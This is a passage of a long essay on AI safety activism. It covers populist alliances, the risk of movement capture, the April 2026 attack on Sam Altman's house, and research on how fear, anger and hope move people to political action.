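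Alex McCoy told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the "anti-politics" of AI safety. McCoy's point that Congress will listen to whoever has organised is a good reason to organise, but it doesn't answer the worry about capture. His own focus on billionaires rather than uncontrollable machines may strengthen that worry. Leicht admitted to Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution to it.

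Others think populist pressure over AI will come whether or not the AI safety movement invites it. *AI populism's warning shots* predicts that most people who protest about AI or regulate it will care less about AI itself than about how it affects beliefs and agendas they already have. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* concludes that reformers should work with populist anger and put up with "ideological discomfort" about their allies. If they are right, populists could still write the laws on AI even if AI safety stays a small expert group and avoids being captured by them.

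Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, has looked at how a broad movement might hold together. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report on AI, told Transformer that climate campaigners disagree about a great deal. Some try to change how the whole public thinks, while others elect green candidates or buy shares in energy companies to press them for changes. She thinks they remain one movement because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Groups campaigning on AI have no such shared aim yet. Hollywood writers who strike over AI clauses want something different from neighbours who oppose a data centre. Rogers suggested that the groups meet regularly to look for a common goal, though she was not sure they would find one. She was more confident that experts underestimate how well the public can understand a complex subject.

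Felix De Simone of PauseAI US says that people can join for any reason as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions. This rule helps preserve the demand for a pause as the group grows, though members may disagree about what a pause should include.

Another supporter of a grassroots movement accepts that people in AI safety are mostly bad at organising, but expects clumsy campaigns to achieve nothing rather than do harm, unless they turn violent or destructive. This supporter wants experienced activists from other causes to train them, and praises a new coalition in Pittsburgh that includes a university effective altruism group, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The unions would bring in people no AI safety group could reach alone. But including one party's supporters and not the other's risks the partisan split that De Simone says the movement must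 avoid "at all costs".

One of Leicht's readers disputed his claim that movements cannot change their demands. Leicht had cited the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a movement that united people around a single demand and faded once they had won. The reader pointed out that much the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader with new demands. But the reader thought this strengthened Leicht's conclusion, because movements whose goals keep expanding rarely produce good policy.

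### What Leicht changed in 2026

Leicht still opposed a pause the following March, when he called it "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had by then introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. A reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, sums up two of his main claims: that AI development was going better than one could have expected, and that centrist politicians would never support a pause.

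The essay also predicted that a populist pause would leave out measures that matter for extinction, such as export controls. A comment under *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* noted that the Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against the dangers of AI, among which it lists "existential risks". Here two populist politicians took up the movement's concern instead of crowding it out, though the bill has so little chance of passing that they risk nothing by proposing it.

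By the summer Leicht had become more open to slowing down. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he said there could be a good version of a "marginal, coordinated slowdown", though he still rejected an indefinite pause. He also sharpened the argument about capture. People who fear for their jobs want AI kept out of workplaces, so they might be satisfied if companies stopped selling AI agents but kept developing them internally. For people who fear extinction, that could be the worst outcome of all, so the two groups could march together for a pause and then want opposite laws.

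He also told ChinaTalk that he doubted catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because few accidents are frightening enough to alarm the public without being catastrophes. The alarm of September 2026 soon went against this forecast, though nobody yet knows whether that alarm will last.

Leicht's best example of capture, in *The Flood*, involves professional lobbyists. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, had drafted a bill of nearly 300 pages. It would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in exchange, stopped states from passing many AI laws of their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading advocacy group for AI safety, ran advertisements against Trahan. They linked the bill to murders and school shootings, and one ended on a candlelight vigil for dead children. By Leicht's account,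 they did not discuss whether the bill would make AI safer. He attributes this approach to the group's alliance with unions, child safety campaigners and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for protection against catastrophe.

Leicht liked the bill, and people who care about extinction could reasonably have opposed it. But if he describes the advertisements correctly, an organisation with no mass membership gave up its sense of proportion to suit its partners. Keeping the public out of AI safety would not be enough to prevent capture, then, because lobbyists need allies too.

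His advice to donors has also shifted. In 2025 he told them to dissociate themselves clearly from movement-building. In *The Flood* he expects employees of AI companies to become very rich and spend heavily on politics whatever anyone advises. He wants them to fund many separate, competing organisations, and tells those who believe in a pause to support groups that call for one. He still dislikes a single broad movement, but now worries as much about a single lobby.

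### What belonging does to judgement

Leicht is concerned with how newcomers affect a movement. The movement may also change how newcomers think, and psychologists have studied two ways this could happen.

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after they talk to each other. They hear more arguments for their side than against it, and each person has some reason to keep up with the group. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Even when they answered privately afterwards, people from Boulder had become more liberal and people from Colorado Springs more conservative. Members of each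 group also agreed with one another more than before.

Later experiments didn't always find this. Kimmo Grönlund and two colleagues in Finland had about 200 people discuss immigration, many of them only with people who shared their view. Opponents of immigration became more open to it even when they talked only among themselves. The Finnish groups had trained moderators and balanced background material, which the Colorado groups lacked. A local PauseAI chapter is more like the Colorado groups, but it could borrow the Finnish method by spending one evening in four on the best arguments against its position.

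Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits one's own group. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of figures that was easy to misread. They told some participants that it described tests of a skin cream, and others that it described crime in cities that had banned concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly. They did much better on the handgun table when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between political groups was widest among the most numerate.

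Later studies have given little support to the conclusion many writers drew from this, that clever people are the most biased. A study of 746 Western Europeans, which used immigration instead of guns, again found that people read figures in favour of their own side, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro and two colleagues found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large American sample. Psychologists also disagree about whether the remaining bias comes from loyalty, since a person may doubt a surprising figure simply because it conflicts with what she has read elsewhere. Nobody has run these tests on AI safety activists, who might be more or less biased than other people.

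Rob Miles described a related danger in his 2023 dialogue with Holly Elmore. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a dust-free room, and political argument to mud wrestling, and he doubted that anyone could switch safely between the two. Someone who argues to win may choose a wording because it persuades, then forget why she chose it and believe the distorted version. She may also express more certainty than she has, and then come to feel it. Miles said he sometimes notices this in himself.

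Elmore thought people could switch, and found the fear of contamination exaggerated. When others warned that protest would corrupt people because it was too much fun, she answered that so far it had mostly been unpleasant. Yet Elmore and Miles also discussed a co-organiser of the October 2023 protest who was not sure a pause was good, but was more confident about advocating one. He may have been right on both points, but the crowd could not have guessed his doubts from the slogan, and a year of leading chants might have weakened them.

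An experiment published in 2024, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, gives Miles some support. Some participants wrote short essays arguing for a position they disagreed with, while others wrote about something neutral. The results did not support the classic prediction that writers would change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. But people who argued against their own view still ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral. Activists mostly say what they already believe, so the effect on them could be smaller, but they also repeat it far more often.

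### Failed prophecies and the comparison with religion

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is the best-known account of how belonging can protect a false belief. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to pose as followers of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. Martin said aliens had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity became more committed when no flood came, and began seeking converts. Critics of the AI safety movement could use the story to predict that the movement would grow more certain each time one of its forecasts failed.

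*When Prophecy Fails* is no longer good evidence that failed predictions make groups stronger, because its story is probably wrong. Drawing on newly opened archives, Thomas Kelly argued in a 2025 article in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences* that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and that it broke up and stopped recruiting soon after. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group. One of them, Henry Riecken, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted bringing about the events that the book treats as its climax. Kelly says that the group's leader, Dorothy Martin, took back her prediction, though not every belief collapsed, and she spent the rest of her life passing on messages from other worlds.

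Ryan Briggs made a gentler version of the comparison with religion in *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022). He imagined a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that people will find heaven if they have prepared and death if they have not. He thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety had the same structure, and he gave them almost no weight because every past claim with that structure had been false. He also noted that effective altruists pledge part of their income, gather to discuss ethics and study key texts in small groups.

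His readers disputed which past claims belong in the comparison. If it includes warnings about new technology and foreign invasion, some came true, including those of physicists in 1942 who said that atomic bombs were possible. Counting predictions of human extinction is also a problem, because nobody could have survived to record a correct one. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, many stories about AI promise a paradise after a period of upheaval, as religious texts about the end of the world often do. That pattern fits company executives who promise abundance at least as well as people who expect everyone to die. Resembling a religious text does not make either group's story true or false. Briggs gives readers a reason to start out sceptical, but they still have to examine the arguments about AI itself.

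One reader defended his belief in AI risk by pointing to the habits of the people around him, who put numbers on their confidence and invite criticism. He worried that these habits would not last, because movements tend to become harder to steer as they grow. He put the chance of a serious decline at probably more than 10 per cent. Another reader thought most early members had weighed the arguments for themselves, while later ones would more likely be drawn in by money, respected leaders or friends who already believed. If so, later members' belief would be weaker evidence that the belief is correct than early members' was.

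### Water, and whether to correct an ally

Many opponents of data centres believe that AI is using up the country's water, which is mostly wrong at the national level. A report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them used about 211 billion more. Together, that is less than the 322 billion gallons or so that Americans took from rivers, lakes and wells on an average day in 2015. The comparison is rough, since much of the water people withdraw flows back, and data centres have multiplied since 2023.

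A single town can still have good reason to worry. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

Concern about water divides potential allies. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, calls it fake. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, mentioned it when he told Transformer that people with a bad understanding of the situation would overwhelm an alliance with the wider anti-AI movement. The admirer of the Pittsburgh coalition thinks such corrections do AI safety far more harm than good, because the public hears that the uneducated masses have got it wrong again. The writer still wants campaigners to correct false beliefs, but to make clear as they do so that they take the wider complaint seriously, for instance that companies build where they like and follow very few rules.

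If a campaigner repeats the claim about water, she says something false. If she stays silent while a partner hands out leaflets that make the claim, she says nothing false herself, but she gains supporters from a mistake she has noticed. If she corrects the mistake, some of those supporters may leave.

Research suggests that corrections anger people less than campaigners fear. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and found none that strengthened belief in the false claim. When they and two colleagues corrected false statements by Donald Trump in other experiments, his supporters became more accurate about the facts and liked him about as much as before. Allies might likewise accept the figures on water and still oppose the data centre. None of these studies measured whether people left a group whose leaders had contradicted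 them.

A movement should still correct its allies, partly for its own sake. Someone who opposes a data centre only because of its water use has no reason to oppose it once the company installs a cooling system that uses hardly any, so the movement can't rely on her to support a pause. Opponents will also find allies' errors sooner or later. In 2025 the blogger Andy Masley showed that a mistake over units had led Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI* to greatly overstate how much water a planned Google data centre in Chile would use. Hao acknowledged the error and remains a prominent critic of AI companies.

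An organiser can start by privately giving the partner group the right figures before its next leaflet. She can also offer a true complaint, such as how much a particular site will take from a town's supply. The success of Avisha NessAiver's video on the subject suggests that a public correction doesn't have to be dull. If the partner keeps printing the false claim, she would have to say publicly that it is wrong and accept that the alliance may end.

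### What radical groups do to moderate ones

Leicht cites research on the radical flank and accepts that confrontational activists can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as clearly distinct. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 participants, who read about a moderate group that campaigned on animal rights or the climate. People supported the moderates more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

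Social Change Lab found a similar but small effect outside the laboratory. It surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month may have contributed. Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping moderates win policy changes, though Insulate Britain said it had failed.

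Violence can set back a whole cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in presidential elections. Using rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protests, he estimated that they shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent in 1968. The range is wide, and riots in dozens of cities are very different from a single attack on a house, but the result is a reason not to assume that any attention helps.

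AI safety does not clearly meet Leicht's condition. Participants in the experiments read about two separate groups, but in AI safety, protesters and researchers often share donors, friends and buildings. Nate Soares and Holly Elmore both spoke at the San Francisco protest in March 2026. A moderate policy group could make the distinction clearer by publishing its funding sources and saying in advance which tactics it rejects. This would be harder to do convincingly after an attack.

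### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Accounts of his motive mix facts, reports and guesses, which need keeping apart:

- **Established:** the attack took place, and police arrested a suspect. An arrest does not prove that he did it.
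- **Reported or alleged:** he was trying to break into the headquarters, and he carried a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier in the year he had written online about death, destiny and existential risk from AI. Over about two years he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.
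- **Conjecture:** he believed that superintelligence would kill everyone and judged arson the lesser evil, or a broader movement would have given him something better to do. Transformer suggests both.

Judging by the reports, whoever owned that manifesto was probably thinking about extinction. It is not clear from them which book, speech or conversation influenced him, if any did, or how much his life and state of mind contributed. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence. Within 48 hours police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, then released them pending investigation. Neither had any reported connection to the first suspect.

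Many people outside AI safety welcomed the attack online. Some joked about it, and at least one asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Anger at AI executives extends well beyond people who worry about superintelligence, though these comments don't measure how common it is.

### Angry language, and anger with somewhere to go

Sherman had already lost a job over violent language. A little over two weeks after the Center for AI Safety made him its director of public engagement, clips circulated from a podcast on which he had said that people who understood the AI race ought to go and burn down the laboratories. The center parted ways with him and said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut down AI development once they learned their lives were at risk.

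His explanation describes an ordinary political demand, so his original wording was inaccurate as well as ill-judged. There is no evidence that the wording led anyone to commit violence, but he was speaking to strangers and could not know which of them would take him literally.

Transformer nevertheless makes a case for organising angry people, arguing that political groups give them a more structured outlet for righteous frustration. It also argues that climate campaigners warned of catastrophe for decades without causing the kind of violence one might have feared. That comparison is reassuring but loose, because few climate activists told the public that a handful of named companies might kill everyone within ten years.

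If an outlet means a place to vent anger, the evidence suggests that it doesn't calm people. In an experiment with 600 students published in 2002, the psychologist Brad Bushman found that those who hit a punching bag while thinking about a person who had insulted them became angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly. A rally that only rehearses a grievance might have the same effect. If police arrested the right man for the April attack, having an outlet on PauseAI's chat server did not prevent him from carrying it out.

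However, organised groups can give members something lawful to do besides vent, and can refuse to keep anyone who will not renounce violence. PauseAI, for example, forbids illegal activity. Groups may also notice when a member becomes dangerous, while someone who reads the same warnings alone at home has nobody to notice. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that an activist from another protest group, Stop AI, had reportedly made. Stop AI said it had already expelled him and warned the police, because other members had heard him give up on nonviolence.

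## Whether fear, anger or hope moves people to act

A warning can frighten people into taking precautions, or frighten them so much that they stop listening. PauseAI counts on the first reaction when it tells speakers to show their worry, while Trippenbach and colleagues expect the second reaction to warnings about human extinction. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly ones about smoking, disease and road accidents. There is less research on anger and hope, and much of it concerns elections, protests and the climate.

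### How a frightening message works

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* (2026) still calls the predominant framework in health communication. She built on Howard Leventhal, who had argued in 1970 that a frightening message starts two separate processes, one for dealing with the danger and one for dealing with the fear. Leventhal could not say when each would win. Witte thought it depended on two judgements, which people make in order:

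1. They judge the threat, asking how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious and likely, they become afraid and go on to judge efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could take it (self-efficacy).
3. If the answer to both is yes, they try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends.
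4. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead. They may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it or decide that someone is manipulating them.

Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, explain that people's judgements of threat and efficacy multiply, while the two parts of each judgement add up. The push towards protective action is roughly (severity + susceptibility) × (response efficacy + self-efficacy). If people think they can do nothing, efficacy is zero, and a more frightening message will not make them act.

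A smoker who reads that cigarettes may kill him can call a clinic that helps people quit. Someone who is convinced and frightened by a video about superintelligence has to work out what she can do. If the video doesn't tell her, she will rely on what she already believes about politics and her own influence. If she concludes that she is powerless, the model predicts that she will dismiss the threat as science fiction or watch something else.

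### What the pooled experiments show

Witte and Mike Allen tested the model in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which combined results from more than 100 articles to estimate average effects. Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, but only a little. The correlations ran from 0.11 to 0.15, which means that the strength of the message accounted for about one or two per cent of the differences between people in these outcomes. Its correlation with defensive reactions, such as denial and avoidance, was slightly higher, at 0.20, so the same message can persuade some people and make others defensive.

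Allen and Witte did not find clear evidence that threat and efficacy multiply each other's effects. Each helped separately, and a frightening message with little efficacy still persuaded people more than a mild one with little efficacy. They suggest that they had too few studies to detect an interaction. But they advise health officials that strong fear appeals work only with an equally strong efficacy message, which is stricter than their results require.

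*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest synthesis of research on frightening messages, covered 127 articles, 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that the average person who received a frightening message ended up closer to the recommended view or behaviour than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. If the messages had no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent. It was about 67 per cent (an effect of 0.43) when the message included a statement about efficacy, and about 58 per cent (0.21) when it did not.

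Several of their other results bear on warnings about AI:

- Highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed the comparison.
- Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be improved attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also told people they were personally at risk changed all three.
- Fear worked about twice as well for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, as for something people had to keep doing, such as exercising.
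- Messages that mentioned death had about half the effect of others when researchers measured it on the same day (0.16 against 0.34). Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count this as a real difference, but their test was a strict one, and it leaves some room for the worry that people shut out reminders of death.

*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, intended to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The conclusion that fear appeals never backfire in any circumstances anyone has identified was therefore too sweeping. A campaign should test a frightening picture before using it, although one such result does not show that backfiring is common.

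### Whether fear works without efficacy

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Gerjo Kok and four colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals. Kok's group had earlier found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. When the group pooled them, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31, and raising efficacy helped only when the threat was high.

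White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín had also worked on the larger synthesis, so each side was defending its own findings.

The two groups studied different questions. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. To study efficacy, they compared experiments that included an efficacy statement with experiments that didn't, but these differed in many other ways too. Kok's group used a better design but had very little data. Both groups found that fear works better with efficacy, but they disagree about whether it has any effect without it.

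Research on single topics supports the sceptics more when it measures behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear did more to make people seek information and change their attitudes than to make them intend to get vaccinated. The only study that counted vaccinations found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* pooled 13 studies of road safety messages and found that the messages frightened people considerably but did not clearly make them drive more safely.

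Most of these experiments also made people look at the message. Allen and Witte point out that nobody knew how many television viewers would have changed the channel. Campaigners on YouTube face the same uncertainty, and laboratory results may overstate the effect of a message that most people would have skipped.

### Why people act together

Health researchers assume that one person can reduce her own risk. Researchers who study protest ask why people join an effort that succeeds only if many others join too. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 182 results on three possible reasons: a sense of injustice, the belief that the group can succeed, and identification with the group. Each correlated at roughly 0.35 with collective action, which included people's intentions as well as what they did.

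Feeling injustice, as anger or resentment, predicted action better than judging that something was unfair. Political identity, such as feeling part of a campaign, predicted action better than belonging to the disadvantaged group. Injustice and group efficacy were better predictors of action against a particular grievance than of action against a lasting disadvantage such as discrimination.

These correlations look much larger than the effects of fear, but the comparison is unfair. Many come from surveys that asked people about their feelings and their willingness to act at the same time, and joining a group may itself make someone angrier and more hopeful. Van Zomeren and colleagues also included experiments, which give better evidence that the three reasons cause action, though mostly for intentions to act rather than action itself. In 2021 Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren updated the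 work with about 400 samples, added moral conviction as a fourth reason, and found that all four predicted action.

Fear is not on the list. A campaigner who warns that superintelligence could kill everyone gives people something to fear, but she doesn't name an injustice. She names one if she adds that a few companies are taking this risk with other people's lives without asking them. Geoffrey Miller and Alex McCoy both do this, and they risk blaming the wrong people.

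### Frightening messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer match for AI than smoking, since nobody can prevent it alone. In "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole studied how people in Britain responded to climate images. Shocking pictures caught people's attention and made the issue seem important, but they left people feeling helpless or made the problem seem remote. Pictures of practical steps, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more able to act but did less to convey that the issue mattered. The researchers relied heavily on interviews and group discussions, and they recorded how people felt, not what they did afterwards.

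*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger test. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a passage from a literary text. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message meant to cause negative emotions. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media, and effort on a dull task. In that task, participants could check numbers on up to eight pages, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

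No message was best at everything:

- Belief rose most, by 2.3 per cent, after an exercise that made climate change feel closer to home.
- Support for policies rose most, by 2.6 per cent, when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future.
- Willingness to share rose by 12.1 per cent after the gloomy message, more than after any other.
- None of the 11 increased tree planting, and the gloomy message was among those that reduced it.

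The last result may be partly due to impatience, because the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to read or complete. After adjusting for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that five messages increased planting, including one about scientific consensus and one about changing social norms, but the gloomy message did not. They suggest that vivid bad news may make an individual's effort seem pointless, which is close to what Witte's model predicts, but they did not test that explanation.

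The gloomy message made even sceptics more willing to share, but it reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. The average participant scored about 86 out of 100 for that belief. Belief that AI could cause extinction is much less settled, so a campaign about AI will reach more people with low to moderate belief, the group in which the gloomy message reduced support.

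Neither of these measures is the same as activism. People only said they would share a fact, and it was about eating less meat and dairy. Planting a tree is a private good deed, and someone who sees the climate as a political problem might reasonably prefer to write to her representative. Still, the experiment gives strong reason not to judge a message by how widely people spread it.

### What anger does

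There is better evidence that anger moves people to political action than that fear does. In 2011 Nicholas Valentino and colleagues asked Americans to recall something in politics that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic. Recalling anger increased their willingness to take part the most, and the researchers found a similar pattern in national election surveys going back to 1980. Samantha Stanley and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 Australians and reported in 2021 that people who were angrier about climate change did more climate activism. Only the first study includes an experiment. People angry about AI also do not yet have an obvious opponent or a date on which to vote against him, as angry voters do in an election.

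Anger can also make people less careful about what is true. Michael MacKuen and colleagues found in 2010 that angry readers preferred news that agreed with them, while anxious readers looked at more opposing views and were more open to compromise. In 2024 Killian McLoughlin, William Brady and colleagues analysed more than a million Facebook links and a large set of Twitter posts. Misinformation provoked more outrage than reliable news did, and outrage helped both to spread. In their experiments, people were more willing to share headlines that outraged them but no better at telling true ones from false. A movement that relies on anger will therefore find it harder to correct its own errors about water use or about what AI companies intend.

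Fear has this problem too. Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian made some participants anxious about immigration and then let them choose what to read. The anxious participants looked for more information, but they read, remembered and agreed with the threatening stories more than the other participants did. A frightened newcomer to AI safety may likewise read a lot and still get a one-sided picture.

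### Two meanings of hope

Hope seems to help when it means believing that change is possible. In studies that Smadar Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren published in 2018, confidence in the group made people more willing to act only if they also felt hopeful that the situation could change. Someone who thinks AI development is unstoppable would therefore have no reason to act just because PauseAI is well organised.

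Hope may make people less likely to act when it means believing that things are going well. In 2016, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that an upbeat account of progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to do more, because they saw less risk and felt less distress. Confidence that other people will act can have a similar effect. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their classmates planned to go. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they decided they weren't needed. The study covered only students and a single march, but the researchers asked about actual attendance, which very few experiments on emotion do.

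In a study of climate advocacy released in 2025, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested 17 messages on about 31,000 Americans. The most consistently effective message said that acting together gets results and feels good. It increased some forms of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This gives some support to communal appeal, since company is a large part of what makes activism enjoyable. Because the message made both claims, readers cannot tell from the study which one mattered.

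Telling people how much they contribute to a problem seems to do little to make them act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that feedback on people's carbon footprints failed to change their behaviour.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The health experiments apply least well to AI campaigns on efficacy. A vaccine protects the person who gets it whatever her neighbours do, but a letter to a legislator about superintelligence protects nobody unless thousands of other people write too, the legislature acts and other countries cooperate. Experts also agree that vaccines work, while people who fear AI disagree about whether a pause would help. A campaigner can therefore honestly claim less for the action she recommends than a doctor can, which gives her a reason to overstate how well it would work.

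If Witte's model applies to AI, the movement's main obstacle may have changed. Before September 2026, surveys found that most people thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. In the model, such people ignore a warning at the first step and never become frightened enough to need reassurance. After the news about Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, more of them may have reached the second step, where they ask what anyone can do. If so, further frightening news would do less to move people to act than a credible answer. This is an inference from health research, and nobody has tested it on AI.

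Under the model, a warning about extinction is more likely to move legislators than voters to act. ControlAI asks lawmakers to do one specific thing they know they can do, such as add their names to a statement. This fits the finding that fear works best for single actions. Fear is least likely to sustain repeated effort, such as a frightened viewer attending an organiser's meetings for two years.

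None of the three feelings has the same effect on every outcome:

| Feeling | Attention | Belief | Sharing | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Makes people look for information, especially threatening information | Small but fairly reliable gains | Large gain in willingness to share from a gloomy climate message | Doubtful unless people see an action that would work |
| Anger | Draws people towards news that agrees with them | Little direct evidence | Helps posts spread, whether true or false | Best supported of the three, mainly by surveys and stated intentions |
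| Hope | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | Some evidence when joined to efficacy | Helps if it means change is possible, but may reduce effort if it means things are going well |

Jasper's idea of moral shock combines fear with outrage, and real messages usually mix feelings too. Allen and Witte cite research showing that fear appeals also cause surprise, anger and sadness. A campaigner therefore cannot choose to evoke only one feeling.

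## How a comforting message can misstate the danger

Frightening messages tend to work best when people also feel able to do something about the danger. This gives campaigners a reason to overstate how much their supporters can do. The exaggeration is easy to miss because it sounds kind. Worried volunteers are unlikely to object when a speaker overstates their chances of averting the danger from AI, whereas sceptics will be eager to correct her if she exaggerates the danger itself.

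### Four false comforts

A speaker can make a catastrophe sound less likely than she thinks it is. She might put the chance at one in five, for example, but tell a nervous audience, "I'm sure the experts will sort this out in time." Doctors soften bad news in a similar way. In *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, Van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues (2020) reviewed 18 studies of how doctors tell people with incurable cancer what to expect. They note that doctors regularly stress the best case and talk of "years" instead of "months".

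A low estimate of the danger can be honest. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, written by someone who moved into the field, complains that people who think about AI every day easily become more scared and more convinced that doom is close. The writer thinks a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to pause AI. Saying "5 per cent" offers false comfort only if the speaker privately thinks the figure is higher.

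A comforting message can also overstate what a campaign can achieve. In Woods and Ace's *I don't feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety*, Kat Woods, who works on AI safety at Nonlinear, explains why she finds the work inspiring. She says that if enough people work hard and think strategically, "we could really achieve utopian improvements to the human condition". The words "if" and "could" keep the sentence from being false, but it leaves out what hard work may not settle, such as whether the technical problem has a solution and whether rival companies will wait for one.

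An angry message that blames a single villain can also be comforting, because people can imagine removing him. The journalist Brian Merchant, whom Transformer quotes, described a popular story in which billionaire AI executives are "uniquely powerful actors". A commenter on *Dying with Whimsy* wondered whether people could stop "the very specific human culprits of this whole mess". These executives do have great power, but if one of them resigned, his company would replace him and its rivals would carry on. In experiments published in 2010, Daniel Sullivan and two colleagues weakened people's sense of control, then had them think about a shadowy, powerful enemy. Those people felt less at risk from other hazards and more in control of their lives. The experiments were small, but they suggest why a story with a villain might reassure people frightened of something harder to picture.

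A campaigner can also give false comfort by treating a single law as enough. If she says, "Once this bill passes, our children will be safe," she ignores every developer outside the country and the chance that the regulator lacks the staff to enforce the law.

The last false comfort is the idea that membership protects people, as in this invented leaflet, "Protect your family. Join your local group today." A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill PauseAI's members too. Joining may also make people feel that they have done their part. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber found that farmers in the American Midwest who worried about global warming tended to make one kind of change and then stop, although several together would have protected them better. Weber suspected that the first change had relieved their worry, but some farmers may have been able to afford only one.

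### How half a point becomes twelve

An invented example shows how far a friendly sentence can mislead. A speaker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, and a 15 per cent chance if her campaign wins the law it wants. She gives the campaign a 10 per cent chance of winning. Its expected value is the chance of winning multiplied by the fall in risk:

0.10 × (20 − 15) = 0.5 percentage points

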